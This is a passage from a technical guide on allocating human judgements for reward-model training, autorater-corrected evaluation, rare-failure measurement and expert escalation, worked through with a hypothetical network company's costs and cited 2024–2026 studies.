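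The Fisher information in one judgement is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. After n judgements, the standard error of the gap g is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), so 100 judgements give a standard error of 0.20 for the evenly matched pair and 0.33 for the lopsided one. The lopsided pair needs 2.8 times as many judgements to reach 0.20.

A reward model scores answers by their features, and the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun shows that the information from a comparison depends on how much those features differ, as well as on p. Close comparisons are therefore not necessarily the best ones to label. Suppose an answer's score is w times its amount of technical detail, and w is about 1. If two answers differ by z points of detail, one judgement gives p(1 − p)z² of information about w.

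| Difference in detail | Chance of picking the more detailed answer | p(1 − p) | Information about w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Engineers are equally likely to choose either of two equally detailed answers, and the company learns nothing about the value of detail from their choice. It learns the most from a pair where engineers choose the same answer 92 per cent of the time.

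### Doubt that labels can remove

When a model predicts a 50 per cent chance that someone will prefer one response to another, it may not have learned what people prefer, or it may have learned that they are evenly split. If half of all customers like a formal greeting and half don't, collecting more labels won't make the next customer's choice easier to predict. A rule that always picks the most uncertain prediction will keep selecting such pairs for labelling, which is why Gruber and colleagues consider it unsuitable when people really disagree.

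One way to tell the two cases apart is to train several reward models on the same data with different random starts or samples. Suppose five models give A chances of 10, 10, 50, 90 and 90 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so the total uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It has two parts:

average of p(1 − p) within the models + variance of p between the models = 0.122 + 0.128

Labels can reduce the second part, because they show which models are wrong. If all five models had predicted 50 per cent, the second part would be zero and the company should spend its money elsewhere. The method fails if all the models lack the same information, for instance because none of them was trained on a question about a new router.

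Gruber and colleagues describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues (2023). Their method first trains a model to predict how much annotators will disagree about each item, then asks people to label the items where this prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty. This also finds items where the main model is 95 per cent sure but people are split, which a search for uncertain predictions would miss.

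### D-optimal design and the price of a label

A reward model built from a language model can have billions of weights, but researchers typically apply D-optimal design only to its last layer, which turns an answer's features into a score and has thousands. The values of these weights that are still plausible after the labels so far form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension per weight. D-optimal design picks the comparisons that shrink its volume most. The value of one more comparison is

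gain = ln(1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z)

Here z lists the differences between the two answers' features, and M is the total information collected so far. The term zᵀM⁻¹z is large when the answers differ in ways that earlier comparisons hardly tested.

Suppose the company has 20 units of information about technical detail and 2 about tone. An evenly matched pair has a gain of 0.012 if it differs by one point in detail and 0.118 if it differs by one point in tone. A lopsided pair about tone, with p = 0.9, still has a gain of 0.044, more than three times that of the evenly matched pair about detail.

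When labels differ in price, the company should rank comparisons by gain per dollar. If the even pair about tone contains two long explanations that take an engineer 12 minutes to read, its label costs $33.83 and brings a gain of 0.0035 per dollar. If the lopsided pair takes 4 minutes, its label costs about $11.28 and brings 0.0039 per dollar, so the company should buy that label first. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of image labelling, describes earlier systems that rank work by benefit and cost. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) applies a similar idea to measurement, with a separate price for each pair of models.

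The formula treats every weight as equally important. It could rank a comparison of two one-line greetings first because labeling it takes ten seconds, even though a bad greeting doesn't cause an outage. The company can correct for this by multiplying the gain by the potential harm, or by setting aside a fixed share of the labels for questions about outages.

### Tests that favour close pairs

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) presents Swiss InfoGain, a method for choosing comparisons that borrows from chess tournaments. It starts with random pairs and updates every item's rating after each round. It then pairs items for which p(1 − p) is highest, where p is the predicted probability that one item beats the other, and drops pairs whose result is already predictable.

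The labels came from a simulation, not from people or AI models. It gave 100 items hidden values and drew the result of each comparison from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to recover the hidden values more accurately than Swiss InfoGain did. The 100 items form only 4,950 different pairs, so random choice had to compare each pair more than three times on average. The result is impressive for ranking a fixed list, but a reward model has to score answers it has never seen.

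Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict the right winner in every pair. They object that D-optimal design reduces uncertainty even where it no longer matters. Suppose the model estimates the gap in one pair at 3, give or take 2, and in another at 0.3, give or take 0.8. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is clear. Zhao and Jun's simpler method subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and requests a label for the pair with the highest result. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the method selects the second.

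Their theory shows how many labels this can save. Suppose d unrelated pairs all have a gap of 1, except for one with a small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, spreading labels evenly requires d/ε² labels, while their method requires d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200.

They tested the method on human preferences that Anthropic had collected earlier, revealing them in batches of 50 and repeating the experiment 50 times. They trained only the last layer of the reward model on the labels. Reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the new method predicted people's preferences more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random, by D-optimal design or by three other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved more slowly, while picking the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. When the reward models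 chose the best of eight answers, two AI judges also favoured the new method, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

The method is weak when people are almost evenly split on a pair. If 52 per cent prefer A, it takes about 2,400 independent judgements to be confident that A is ahead, even though a mistake about the winner would hardly matter. The theory also assumes that no pair is an exact tie, so a company should cap the number of labels it buys for each kind of comparison.

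### A test that favours distant pairs

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had 30 AI models answer each question. A group of small reward models predicted each answer's score and how uncertain that prediction was, and a selection rule picked one pair of answers per question. An AI judge, rather than a person, then rated both answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was preferred. The researchers trained the reward models on the results before starting the next batch.

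Two of the rules were new. DRTS draws a plausible score for every answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair of answers with the largest plausible gap in score. The table shows how much each rule's data improved a tuned model, averaged over four benchmarks, and how much it improved a separately trained reward model.

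| Rule for choosing the pair | Tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer over a small one's, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

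Models tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat models tuned on 60,000 random pairs. The savings in labels were smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original dataset. In tuning, more than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The savings also exclude the computing needed to produce 30 answers to every question.

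### When to choose close or distant pairs

The results are consistent given what each experiment was designed to learn. In the tournament simulation, every item has its own rating, so all pairs are equally different and only p(1 − p) varies, which makes close pairs the most informative. Zhao and Jun want to predict the right winner in every pair, which is hard only when the gap is small.

Melikidze and colleagues mostly tuned models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely. If both answers are good, this trains the AI away from a good answer. The label may also be wrong, since at p = 0.55 it contradicts the majority 45 per cent of the time. Pairing a good answer with a bad one gives a clearer training signal, even though the label is easy to guess.

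DeltaQwen gave the best tuning result in the table without any purchased labels. If an AI can predict which answer will win, a company wastes money by paying an engineer $33.83 to confirm it. A result from Ding and colleagues supports this. They used AI labels wherever they didn't buy a true one, and in one of their datasets the AI labels scored 81.9 out of 100 for accuracy. Replacing a random 20 per cent of them with true labels raised that to 85.5. An older active method, which picks the pairs on which the model's own preference is strongest, raised it only to 82.9, presumably because most of the AI labels it replaced were already right.

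The network company should therefore let an AI label the distant pairs and have engineers label the pairs the AI may get wrong. It should take the distant pairs from many models, since DeltaQwen's single fixed pairing produced by far the worst reward model.

### Whom to ask

Annotators differ in reliability, so the company can choose the person along with the comparison. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The company can pick the comparison first and then rank the available people, or it can score every combination of comparison and person, often by multiplying the comparison's usefulness by the person's past performance. The first way is simpler, but the company may pick a comparison that nobody on duty can judge.

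*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) extends D-optimal design to choosing comparisons and annotators together. An annotator's reliability β multiplies the gap g, so one judgement provides information β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, with p calculated from βg. The method picks the comparison and annotator that together add the most to the total information. In theory, the method gives at least as much information as choosing only the comparisons or only the annotators, and the paper's simulations and tests on preference datasets support this.

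Liu and colleagues also prove that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. With a gap of 1, an annotator with β = 1 provides 0.197 units of information and a less reliable one with β = 0.5 provides 0.059. With a gap of 4, the reliable annotator provides only 0.018 and the other provides 0.026. At that gap, the reliable annotator will almost certainly pick the better answer, so the choice reveals little about the gap's size. The other annotator's occasional mistakes reveal more. Liu and colleagues conclude that a company should not ask only lawyers about legal answers, but the theorem supports this weakly because it shows only that exceptions exist. In this example, having the reliable annotator judge a closer comparison would provide far more information than having either annotator judge the one with a gap of 4.

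Prices make a bigger difference. With a gap of 1, an engineer with β = 1 provides 0.006 units per dollar and a crowd worker with β = 0.5 provides 0.055, more than nine times as much. If the question is about routers and the crowd worker's β is 0.1, the engineer provides about 2.5 times as much per dollar as the crowd worker. The company therefore needs to estimate reliability for each topic before it can choose people this way.

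### Whose preferences the labels represent

A rule that maximises average improvement can neglect small groups. Ding and colleagues prove that it may leave one group poorly represented even when the budget could have met every group's needs. Their welfare-aware method values a label for a particular person at roughly

s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here, s is the expected error of the AI's label, w is the priority that the company gives the person's group, and U measures how accurately the current labels represent that person, where 1 is perfect. When ρ = 1, the last factor has no effect. When ρ = −5, a label for someone whose U is 0.75 counts about twice as much as an equally doubtful label for someone whose U is 0.90.

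With true labels for 20 per cent of comparisons and ρ = 1, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the people raised that group's accuracy by 9 to 10 points and gave it more than a third of the budget. With the same doubling and ρ = −5, the group still gained about 4 points, and the overall average fell by at most 0.2 points.

These differences almost vanished after training. In the two datasets where the researchers varied the settings, each measure of the trained model's accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. In a small test with 13 human raters, answers from a model trained this way ranked 2.30 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for a model trained on all the true labels. Real customers may differ more than these synthetic ones. A company that can't estimate U for each customer can still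 guarantee every important group a minimum number of labels.

### The case for choosing at random

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection while tuning models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its rule picked the questions on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. AI judges, including versions of GPT-5, supplied all the labels. Active selection did not consistently improve on random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

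This seems to contradict *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which also favoured large gaps. A likely reason is that the model being tuned wrote all the answers in Oh and colleagues' experiments, so few pairs included a really bad answer. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues also tried only one selection rule, and they note that much larger models might behave differently.

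The main objection to active selection is that it may not reduce the number of judgements needed. The extra computing time matters little when people do the labelling. Avoiding even 10 per cent of 300 judgements by engineers would save about $1,000, which buys a lot of computing.

Active selection did help the weakest model Oh and colleagues tested, Gemma 2B. When one of the judges provided the feedback for training it to avoid harmful answers, random selection cut its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs failed badly. With active selection, accuracy stayed the same.

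Random choice also does badly when wrong labels can ruin the training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and logic problems, using each model's own most common answer as the label for most of them. Wrong labels reinforced themselves until performance collapsed. Supplying correct answers from existing answer keys for a random subset of problems did not prevent the collapse. Supplying them where they would change the training signal most did prevent it, but this ideal rule can only be applied if the answers are known in advance. A practical version that predicts the change, with correct answers for 20 per cent of problems, came much closer to the performance of training on all the correct answers.

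Active selection also means waiting for one batch of labels before choosing the next. With four engineers who make 100 judgements a week, the company can label in batches of 50, refit the model overnight after each batch, and lose almost no time. The delay matters more with crowd workers who could finish thousands of comparisons in a day. Larger batches reduce the delay but may contain 50 versions of the same question. D-optimal design can avoid this repetition, because the company can update M after each pick without knowing which answer will win.

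Another problem is that the chosen data suits the model used to choose it. A comparison that was useful because this year's reward model was uncertain about it may be useless for training next year's. The results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* are partly reassuring, since DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best methods across four collections of questions and two other tuning algorithms. But every tuned model started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the experiments don't show whether the data would suit a different one.

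The network company can test active selection with labels it was going to buy anyway. It chooses 150 comparisons at random and 150 actively, trains a reward model on each set, and tests both models on 400 other randomly chosen comparisons that engineers have already judged. If the two models disagree on a fifth of these, a difference in accuracy of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. If neither model is clearly more accurate, random selection is the better default, because it involves no waiting and its labels also show what typical customers' questions look like.

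## Spending human judgements on evaluation

Evaluation also starts from a random sample. To estimate an error rate that could be near 50 per cent with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, the network company needs 400 judgements, which cost about $13,500 at $33.83 each. An autorater could score far more answers for the same money, but its average would include its mistakes. In prediction-powered inference, the autorater scores every answer, and a smaller number of human judgements is used to correct the average.

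### Correcting an autorater

Suppose the autorater reads 1,000 answers and marks 120 as wrong. Engineers check a random sample of 100 answers. They find five wrong ones that the autorater missed and two right ones that it flagged, so its count for the sample was three too low. Each checked answer represents ten, so the company adds 30 to the 120 and estimates an error rate of 15 per cent.

In symbols, the estimate is the average over all T items of

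G + (H − G) × ξ/π

G is the autorater's score for an item (here 1 for wrong and 0 for right), and H is the score a person would give it. ξ is 1 if a person judged the item and 0 if nobody did, and π is the probability with which the company sent such items to people. The second part is zero for an item that nobody judged. If π = 0.1, the autorater's mistake on a judged item counts ten times. Since ξ/π averages 1, the G terms cancel out over many samples, and the estimate centres on the score people would have given. A bad autorater therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

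The probabilities can differ between items, but the company has to know them and none can be zero. If engineers pick the answers that catch their eye, nobody knows π and the correction fails. Very small probabilities make the estimate too sensitive to single mistakes. In a batch of 1,000 answers, one mistake found at π = 0.01 moves the estimate by 10 percentage points.

### What share of items should go to people

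Angelopoulos and colleagues work out the best share when every item has the same probability p of going to a person. The expected squared error of the estimate is

[Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p] / T

and the cost is T × (c_h × p + c_g). Var(H) is the variance of the human scores from item to item, and MSE is the average squared difference between the autorater's score and the human one. A human judgement costs c_h and an autorater score costs c_g. A higher p makes each item more informative but leaves money for fewer items. Multiplying error by cost gives one term that rises with p and one that falls, as in the formula for judgements per item, and the product is smallest when the two are equal:

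p = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE)]

An autorater might cost a hundredth as much as an engineer's judgement and disagree with engineers on 10 per cent of answers, so that MSE is 0.1. If half the AI's answers are wrong, Var(H) is 0.25. The best p is then √(0.01 × 0.1/0.15) = 0.082, so engineers judge about 8 per cent of items. Error times cost is 0.126, compared with 0.25 for human judgements alone, so the same precision costs about half as much. The company doesn't need to find the best p exactly, because halving or doubling it raises the cost by only about 5 per cent.

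The active version sends people more of the items that the autorater is likely to get wrong. The best probability of sending an item to a person is proportional to √u, where u is the expected squared error of the autorater's score on that item. Above a threshold value of u, a person judges every item. Suppose the autorater is wrong on 2 per cent of easy answers and 18 per cent of hard ones, and that half the answers are easy and half are hard. Engineers should then see 3.7 per cent of the easy answers and 11 per cent of the hard ones.

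| Method, for a standard error of 2.5 points | Answers scored | Human judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers only | 400 | 400 | $13,500 |
| Autorater, with one fixed rate for engineers | 2,200 | 180 | $6,800 |
| Autorater, with engineers seeing more hard answers | 1,990 | 146 | $5,600 |

As the autorater improves, the best share shrinks, but it shouldn't reach zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar point for ranking models. A perfect judge would let the share of human judgements fall towards zero. But people's preferences are noisy and even a very accurate judge can't reproduce each one, so ranking models reliably requires continuing to collect human judgements.

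### Tests of the method

The formulas need Var(H), MSE and u, which the company doesn't know at the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of getting them when estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. When they transferred the settings from comparisons between other models, the active method needed about 40 per cent of the baseline budget to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points. When they instead had the strong rater judge the first 200 items and estimated the settings from those, the absolute gains were smaller.

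In this test, the strong rater's judgements were majority votes of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the weak rater was a much smaller model trained to predict them. The 40 per cent figure therefore comes from using one AI in place of another, not in place of a person. A separate test used human labels for whether an answer was correct and supported by a document. The autorater helped there too, but using its estimated uncertainty to choose which items people should label was little better than labelling at a fixed rate, because that uncertainty hardly varied between items.

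A 200-item start is also expensive for the network company. It would cost $6,766 and use more human judgements than the 180 needed for the whole evaluation in the second row of the table. The company can use those 200 judgements in the estimate, but it saves little unless it wants more precision than they already give. Old evaluations of a similar model are a cheaper source for the settings. If there are none, a fixed rate of 5 to 15 per cent is a reasonable starting point.

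When the company has only a few dozen human judgements, the correction is very noisy. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the AI's failure rate together with the autorater's two error rates, and keep those error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. If the autorater caught 8 of 10 wrong answers, they assume it catches between about 60 and 88 per cent of wrong answers. This can bias the estimated failure rate slightly but makes it steadier. In their tests, the method cut the mean squared error by up to roughly 9 per cent, or 30 per cent in a version that treats items differently according to the autorater's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

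### Why an autorater rarely saves more than half

A refinement of prediction-powered inference gives the autorater's scores a weight between 0 and 1. With the best weight and unlimited autorater scores, the company needs 1 − ρ² times as many human judgements as it would without an autorater, where ρ is the correlation between G and H. In the first section, the autorater wasn't worth using when it and the AI were each wrong on 10 per cent of answers, but weighting its scores can make it somewhat useful. If it catches half of the AI's wrong answers, ρ² is 0.20, and a weight of 0.44 saves up to 20 per cent of the judgements.

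*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many scores it provides. The paper also proves that no other unbiased method can do better with the same randomly sampled yes-or-no scores.

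To see where the limit comes from, suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A judge no more accurate than the AI makes at least 100 mistakes. If it makes exactly 100, it helps most when all of them are right answers flagged as wrong. The 800 unflagged answers are then certain to be right, and each of the 200 flagged ones has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so the company still needs 56 per cent as many human judgements. If only 1 per cent of the answers were wrong, it would need 50.5 per cent.

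In the table's worked case, the number of human judgements fell from 400 to 180, a cut of more than half. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the AI in that case is right half the time and the autorater agrees with engineers 90 per cent of the time. The autorater makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the AI, and for such a judge the theorem's general version allows up to a tenfold reduction in human judgements. But the company presumably wants its AI to improve, and once the AI is right on 90 per cent of answers, the same autorater can save at most half the judgements.

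In practice the savings are often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. It was less than half in every case except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. These were the leading models of 2024, but the argument depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it still applies when a company tests a new leading model with last year's best model.

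The limit has two exceptions. Judging can be much easier than answering, as when a program can test whether a command works, and then even a weak model can be a good judge. The theorem also assumes that people judge a random sample. In the example with 200 flagged answers, engineers who checked only those would need 11 per cent of the judgements, but the company would first have to know that the autorater never misses a wrong answer. With the autorater that catches half of the wrong answers, the best split between flagged and unflagged answers needs 73 per cent of the judgements, compared with 80 per cent for random sampling. When Dorner and colleagues tested sampling by groups, the judge still rarely saved more than half of the human judgements.

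### Showing that the error rate is low enough

Sometimes the company only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit, say 5 per cent, before it releases a new version. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, translate such a limit into the share of answers that an autorater would flag:

flagged share at the limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit

TPR is the share of wrong answers the autorater flags, and FPR is the share of right answers it flags by mistake. With a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent, the autorater would flag 14 per cent of the answers from an AI exactly at the 5 per cent limit. The test then subtracts a safety margin, because the company estimates the TPR and FPR from a limited number of human judgements.

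That margin can make the autorater useless. Suppose engineers judge 200 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and the autorater scores another 10,000. To keep the risk of approving an AI at the limit to 5 per cent, the share of answers flagged must be below 10.5 per cent. The autorater flags 10 per cent of right answers, so the AI would need a true error rate of about 0.6 per cent to pass. With only the 200 human judgements, it would pass with an observed error rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the FPR. If the FPR were 1 per cent, an AI with a true error rate of about 3.4 per cent would be on the borderline of passing, and the autorater would be well worth having.

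Feng and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which the autorater helps and confirm them on two datasets about abusive comments and one about the safety of AI answers. For a company with a good AI, the autorater's number of false alarms matters more than its overall accuracy.

### One budget for many topics

The company may want separate error rates for questions about routers, billing and passwords. Under the rule from Ye and colleagues, the number of human labels for each topic should be proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the topic's importance, A is the variance left after using the autorater, and c is the price of a label. If router questions are nine times as important as password questions, have four times the remaining variance and cost four times as much to judge, the ratio is √(9 × 4/4) = 3, so router questions get three times as many labels and twelve times as much money.

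The method updates its estimates of A as labels come in and adds an allowance for uncertainty to each one, so that a topic that looked easy by chance can still receive more labels. In simulations with 100 survey questions, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7 per cent fewer labels. It saved much less in the real survey, where the equal split was more accurate below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question.

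Yes-or-no questions caused most of the trouble at small budgets. When the first few answers to such a question happen to be nearly identical, its estimated variance is tiny, so the method moves on to other questions while the estimate is still wrong. The network company could make the same mistake with routers if the first ten answers it checks are all correct. It should set a minimum number of judgements for each important topic and use the square-root rule only for the rest of the budget. The rule is most useful when topics differ in several ways at once. In versions of the real survey where importance, price and difficulty varied together, the error was up to 40 per cent lower than with an equal split.

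A better autorater can reduce A only so far, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. The survey's respondents answered the same questions twice, and their two sets of answers agreed 82 per cent of the time on average. The AI's predictions agreed with the later answers 76 per cent of the time.

### Mixing true labels with comparisons

Some quantities are expensive to measure, but judging which of two estimates is closer costs less. Suppose the company wants to know how many minutes of downtime a wrong answer causes on average. Two AI models each estimate the downtime for every wrong answer. An engineer can rebuild the customer's network and measure the downtime, which costs $250, or say which estimate looks closer, which costs $25.

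Dong and colleagues study this kind of choice. Some true measurements are always necessary. If the guesses are 10 and 20 minutes, the engineer will say that 20 is closer whether the truth is 30 minutes or 300. As the share of true measurements approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit.

Comparisons belong in the best plan if

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

Here ρ is the price of a true label divided by the price of a comparison (not the correlation from earlier). For an average, e₁ is the total variance of the true values, e₃ is the part that the AI guesses explain, and e₂ is the part that the guesses and the comparison explain together. If those parts are 100, 40 and 60 per cent of the total, the right-hand side is 60/20 = 3. A true label costs ten times as much as a comparison, so ρ is 10, which is more than 3, and the company should buy some of both. If comparisons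 raised the explained part only from 40 to 45 per cent, the right-hand side would be 60/5 = 12, and this condition would no longer justify buying them.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, with guesses from two AI models. It gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true labels, and the intervals still contained the right value about as often as they should. But the researchers derived the comparisons from the human ratings instead of asking people to make them, so every comparison was correct. They also used 1,000 labelled requests to plan the purchases and then left them out of the final estimate. At $250 per measurement, that many labels would cost the company $250,000. The formula is still useful for a rough decision based on a few dozen measurements.

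### Rare, severe failures

All of these methods estimate averages, and an average can hide the failures that matter most. An AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time still gives 100 wrong answers in every 100,000, and one of them might disconnect a hospital. To measure a small failure rate p with a standard error of ε, the company needs a random sample of about

n = p / ε²

For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a standard error one tenth as large, n is 0.001/0.0001² = 100,000 judgements. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rate of 1 in 100,000, which needs 10 million. Showing only that the rate is below some level takes fewer judgements. If engineers check 3,000 random answers and find no failures, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. That still costs about $101,000, and if the sample contains even one failure,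 the company can't claim this.

Failures tend to cluster, so testing can focus on the inputs where they are more likely. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, about 82 per cent of a model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their method learns which values tend to produce failures, tests those more often, and gives each failure found there a smaller weight, on the same principle as dividing by π. It needed up to 156 times fewer test runs than random sampling, but only about 4 or 16 times fewer in some other cases.

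Failures that don't cluster limit the saving. Suppose one router model accounts for 1 per cent of the company's questions and 80 per cent of its severe failures. The best plan draws 16 per cent of the sample from questions about that router and cuts the total from 100,000 judgements to about 28,000. Most of those 28,000 go into finding the other 20 per cent of failures, which could be anywhere among the remaining questions.

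Other methods reduce the number of AI outputs that need checking. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) needed only 1,000 outputs for most questions to match estimates made from 10,000 per question. It sampled harmful outputs more often and corrected for the oversampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, shift sampling towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. Both methods still generate many outputs, so a company needs a program or an autorater to check most of them. Kim and colleagues did not need human judgements because every maths problem had a known answer.

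An autorater reduces the number of answers engineers have to read, but the answers it flags don't reveal how many failures it missed. Suppose it scores 100,000 answers, of which 100 are severe failures. It catches 90 of them and also flags 1 per cent of the good answers. Engineers then have 1,089 flagged answers to check, about one in twelve of which is a real failure. The other 10 failures are among the nearly 99,000 unflagged answers. If engineers also check a random 1 per cent of those, they will probably find no failures and estimate a total of 90. About one time in ten they will find one, and because each sampled answer represents 100 unflagged ones, their estimate will rise to 190. The estimate is correct on average, but any single evaluation will be either slightly too low or much too high. Its standard error is still only about 32 failures, compared with 69 if the same 2,078 judgements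 were spent on a purely random sample.

It is therefore better to evaluate severe failures separately, with their own budget. Engineers can write questions likely to cause them, which is a good way to find failures to fix but gives little indication of how often they occur. They can also measure how many failures the autorater catches by inserting known ones among the answers, as long as these resemble real failures.

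### Signs of a misleading evaluation

The most common reason for trusting an autorater is that it usually agrees with people, but such an autorater can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose an autorater is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more. On the questions the autorater gets wrong, a model agrees with it only when the model is wrong too. Model A therefore agrees with the autorater on 95 questions and model B on only 85, so the autorater ranks the worse model first. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the models being evaluated get right everything the autorater gets right and more. If the company knows only that the autorater agrees with people 90 per cent of the time, it can trust the ranking only when the models' true scores differ by more than 20 percentage points.

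For the same reason, a correction based on last year's model may not fit this year's. The autorater might miss the old version's mistakes and score the new version too low because its style is unfamiliar. The company should buy some new human judgements for every version it evaluates, and distrust an improvement that appears in the autorater's scores but not in the human ones.

Claims that an autorater agrees with people more than people agree with each other also need checking. Two independent engineers with 80 per cent accuracy agree on only 68 per cent of answers, as in the earlier example. An autorater with the same accuracy agrees with the majority vote of three such engineers on 74 per cent. It looks better than the engineers only because it is compared with the majority, which is right more often than any one of them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this kind of distortion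 in evaluations of AI-written code summaries and descriptions of code changes. When human raters disagreed, comparing AI judges with a pooled label often made the AI judges seem to match or surpass people. A fairer test compares both the autorater and each engineer with the majority of the other engineers.

A reported failure rate of zero should always come with the number of cases checked. No failures in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent. Methods that search for rare failures can also mislead, because according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) some of them return an estimate of zero when they find no input that triggers the failure. An estimate can also be unreliable because it depends on one or two heavily weighted judgements. To check for this, the company can remove the most influential judgement and recalculate. If the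 error rate drops from 15 to 5 per cent, the company needs more human judgements of the items it rarely sampled.

Even a correct estimate applies only to the questions and conditions in the test. Customers may ask about a router released after the test, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The company can reduce the first problem by sampling new real questions each month and comparing the error rate with the previous month's.

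## Deciding which live cases to send to an expert

An evaluation can show that 10 per cent of the AI's answers are wrong, but not which ones. In live review, the network company has to decide whether to send each draft to an expert, using only an estimate of the chance that the draft is wrong.

### The escalation rule

A draft should go to an engineer when the chance of an error, multiplied by what the error would cost, exceeds the price of a review. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) writes the same rule as an accuracy threshold:

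escalate if the chance that the AI is right is below 1 − (price of a review / cost of an error)

If a review costs $25.37 and a wrong answer costs $300, any draft with more than an 8.5 per cent chance of being wrong should go to an engineer.

This assumes that the engineer notices every error. If engineers catch only 70 per cent of errors, the break-even chance of error rises to 25.37 / (0.7 × 300) = 12.1 per cent. Engineers can also spoil correct drafts. If they spoil 2 per cent of the correct drafts they read, and each spoiled draft also costs $300, the break-even chance rises to 14.5 per cent.

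The cost of an error matters as much as its probability. These break-even points use the 70 per cent catch rate and ignore spoiled drafts:

| Question about | Cost of a wrong answer | Escalate if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Where to find a manual | $20 | never |
| A bill | $100 | 36% |
| An office router | $300 | 12% |
| A hospital's network | $5,000 | 0.7% |

A single confidence threshold for all four would waste reviews on manuals and let dangerous hospital answers through.

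An inconclusive answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is unsure of it. *READY or Not* (2026) deals with an AI that classifies medical cases as yes, no or indeterminate, and "indeterminate" can be the correct verdict when data are missing. Sending every such verdict to a person uses up reviews on answers that may well be right. If the network company's AI replies that nobody can diagnose the fault without a log file, the company should estimate how likely that reply is to be right, as with any other draft.

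### Why raw confidence is a poor guide

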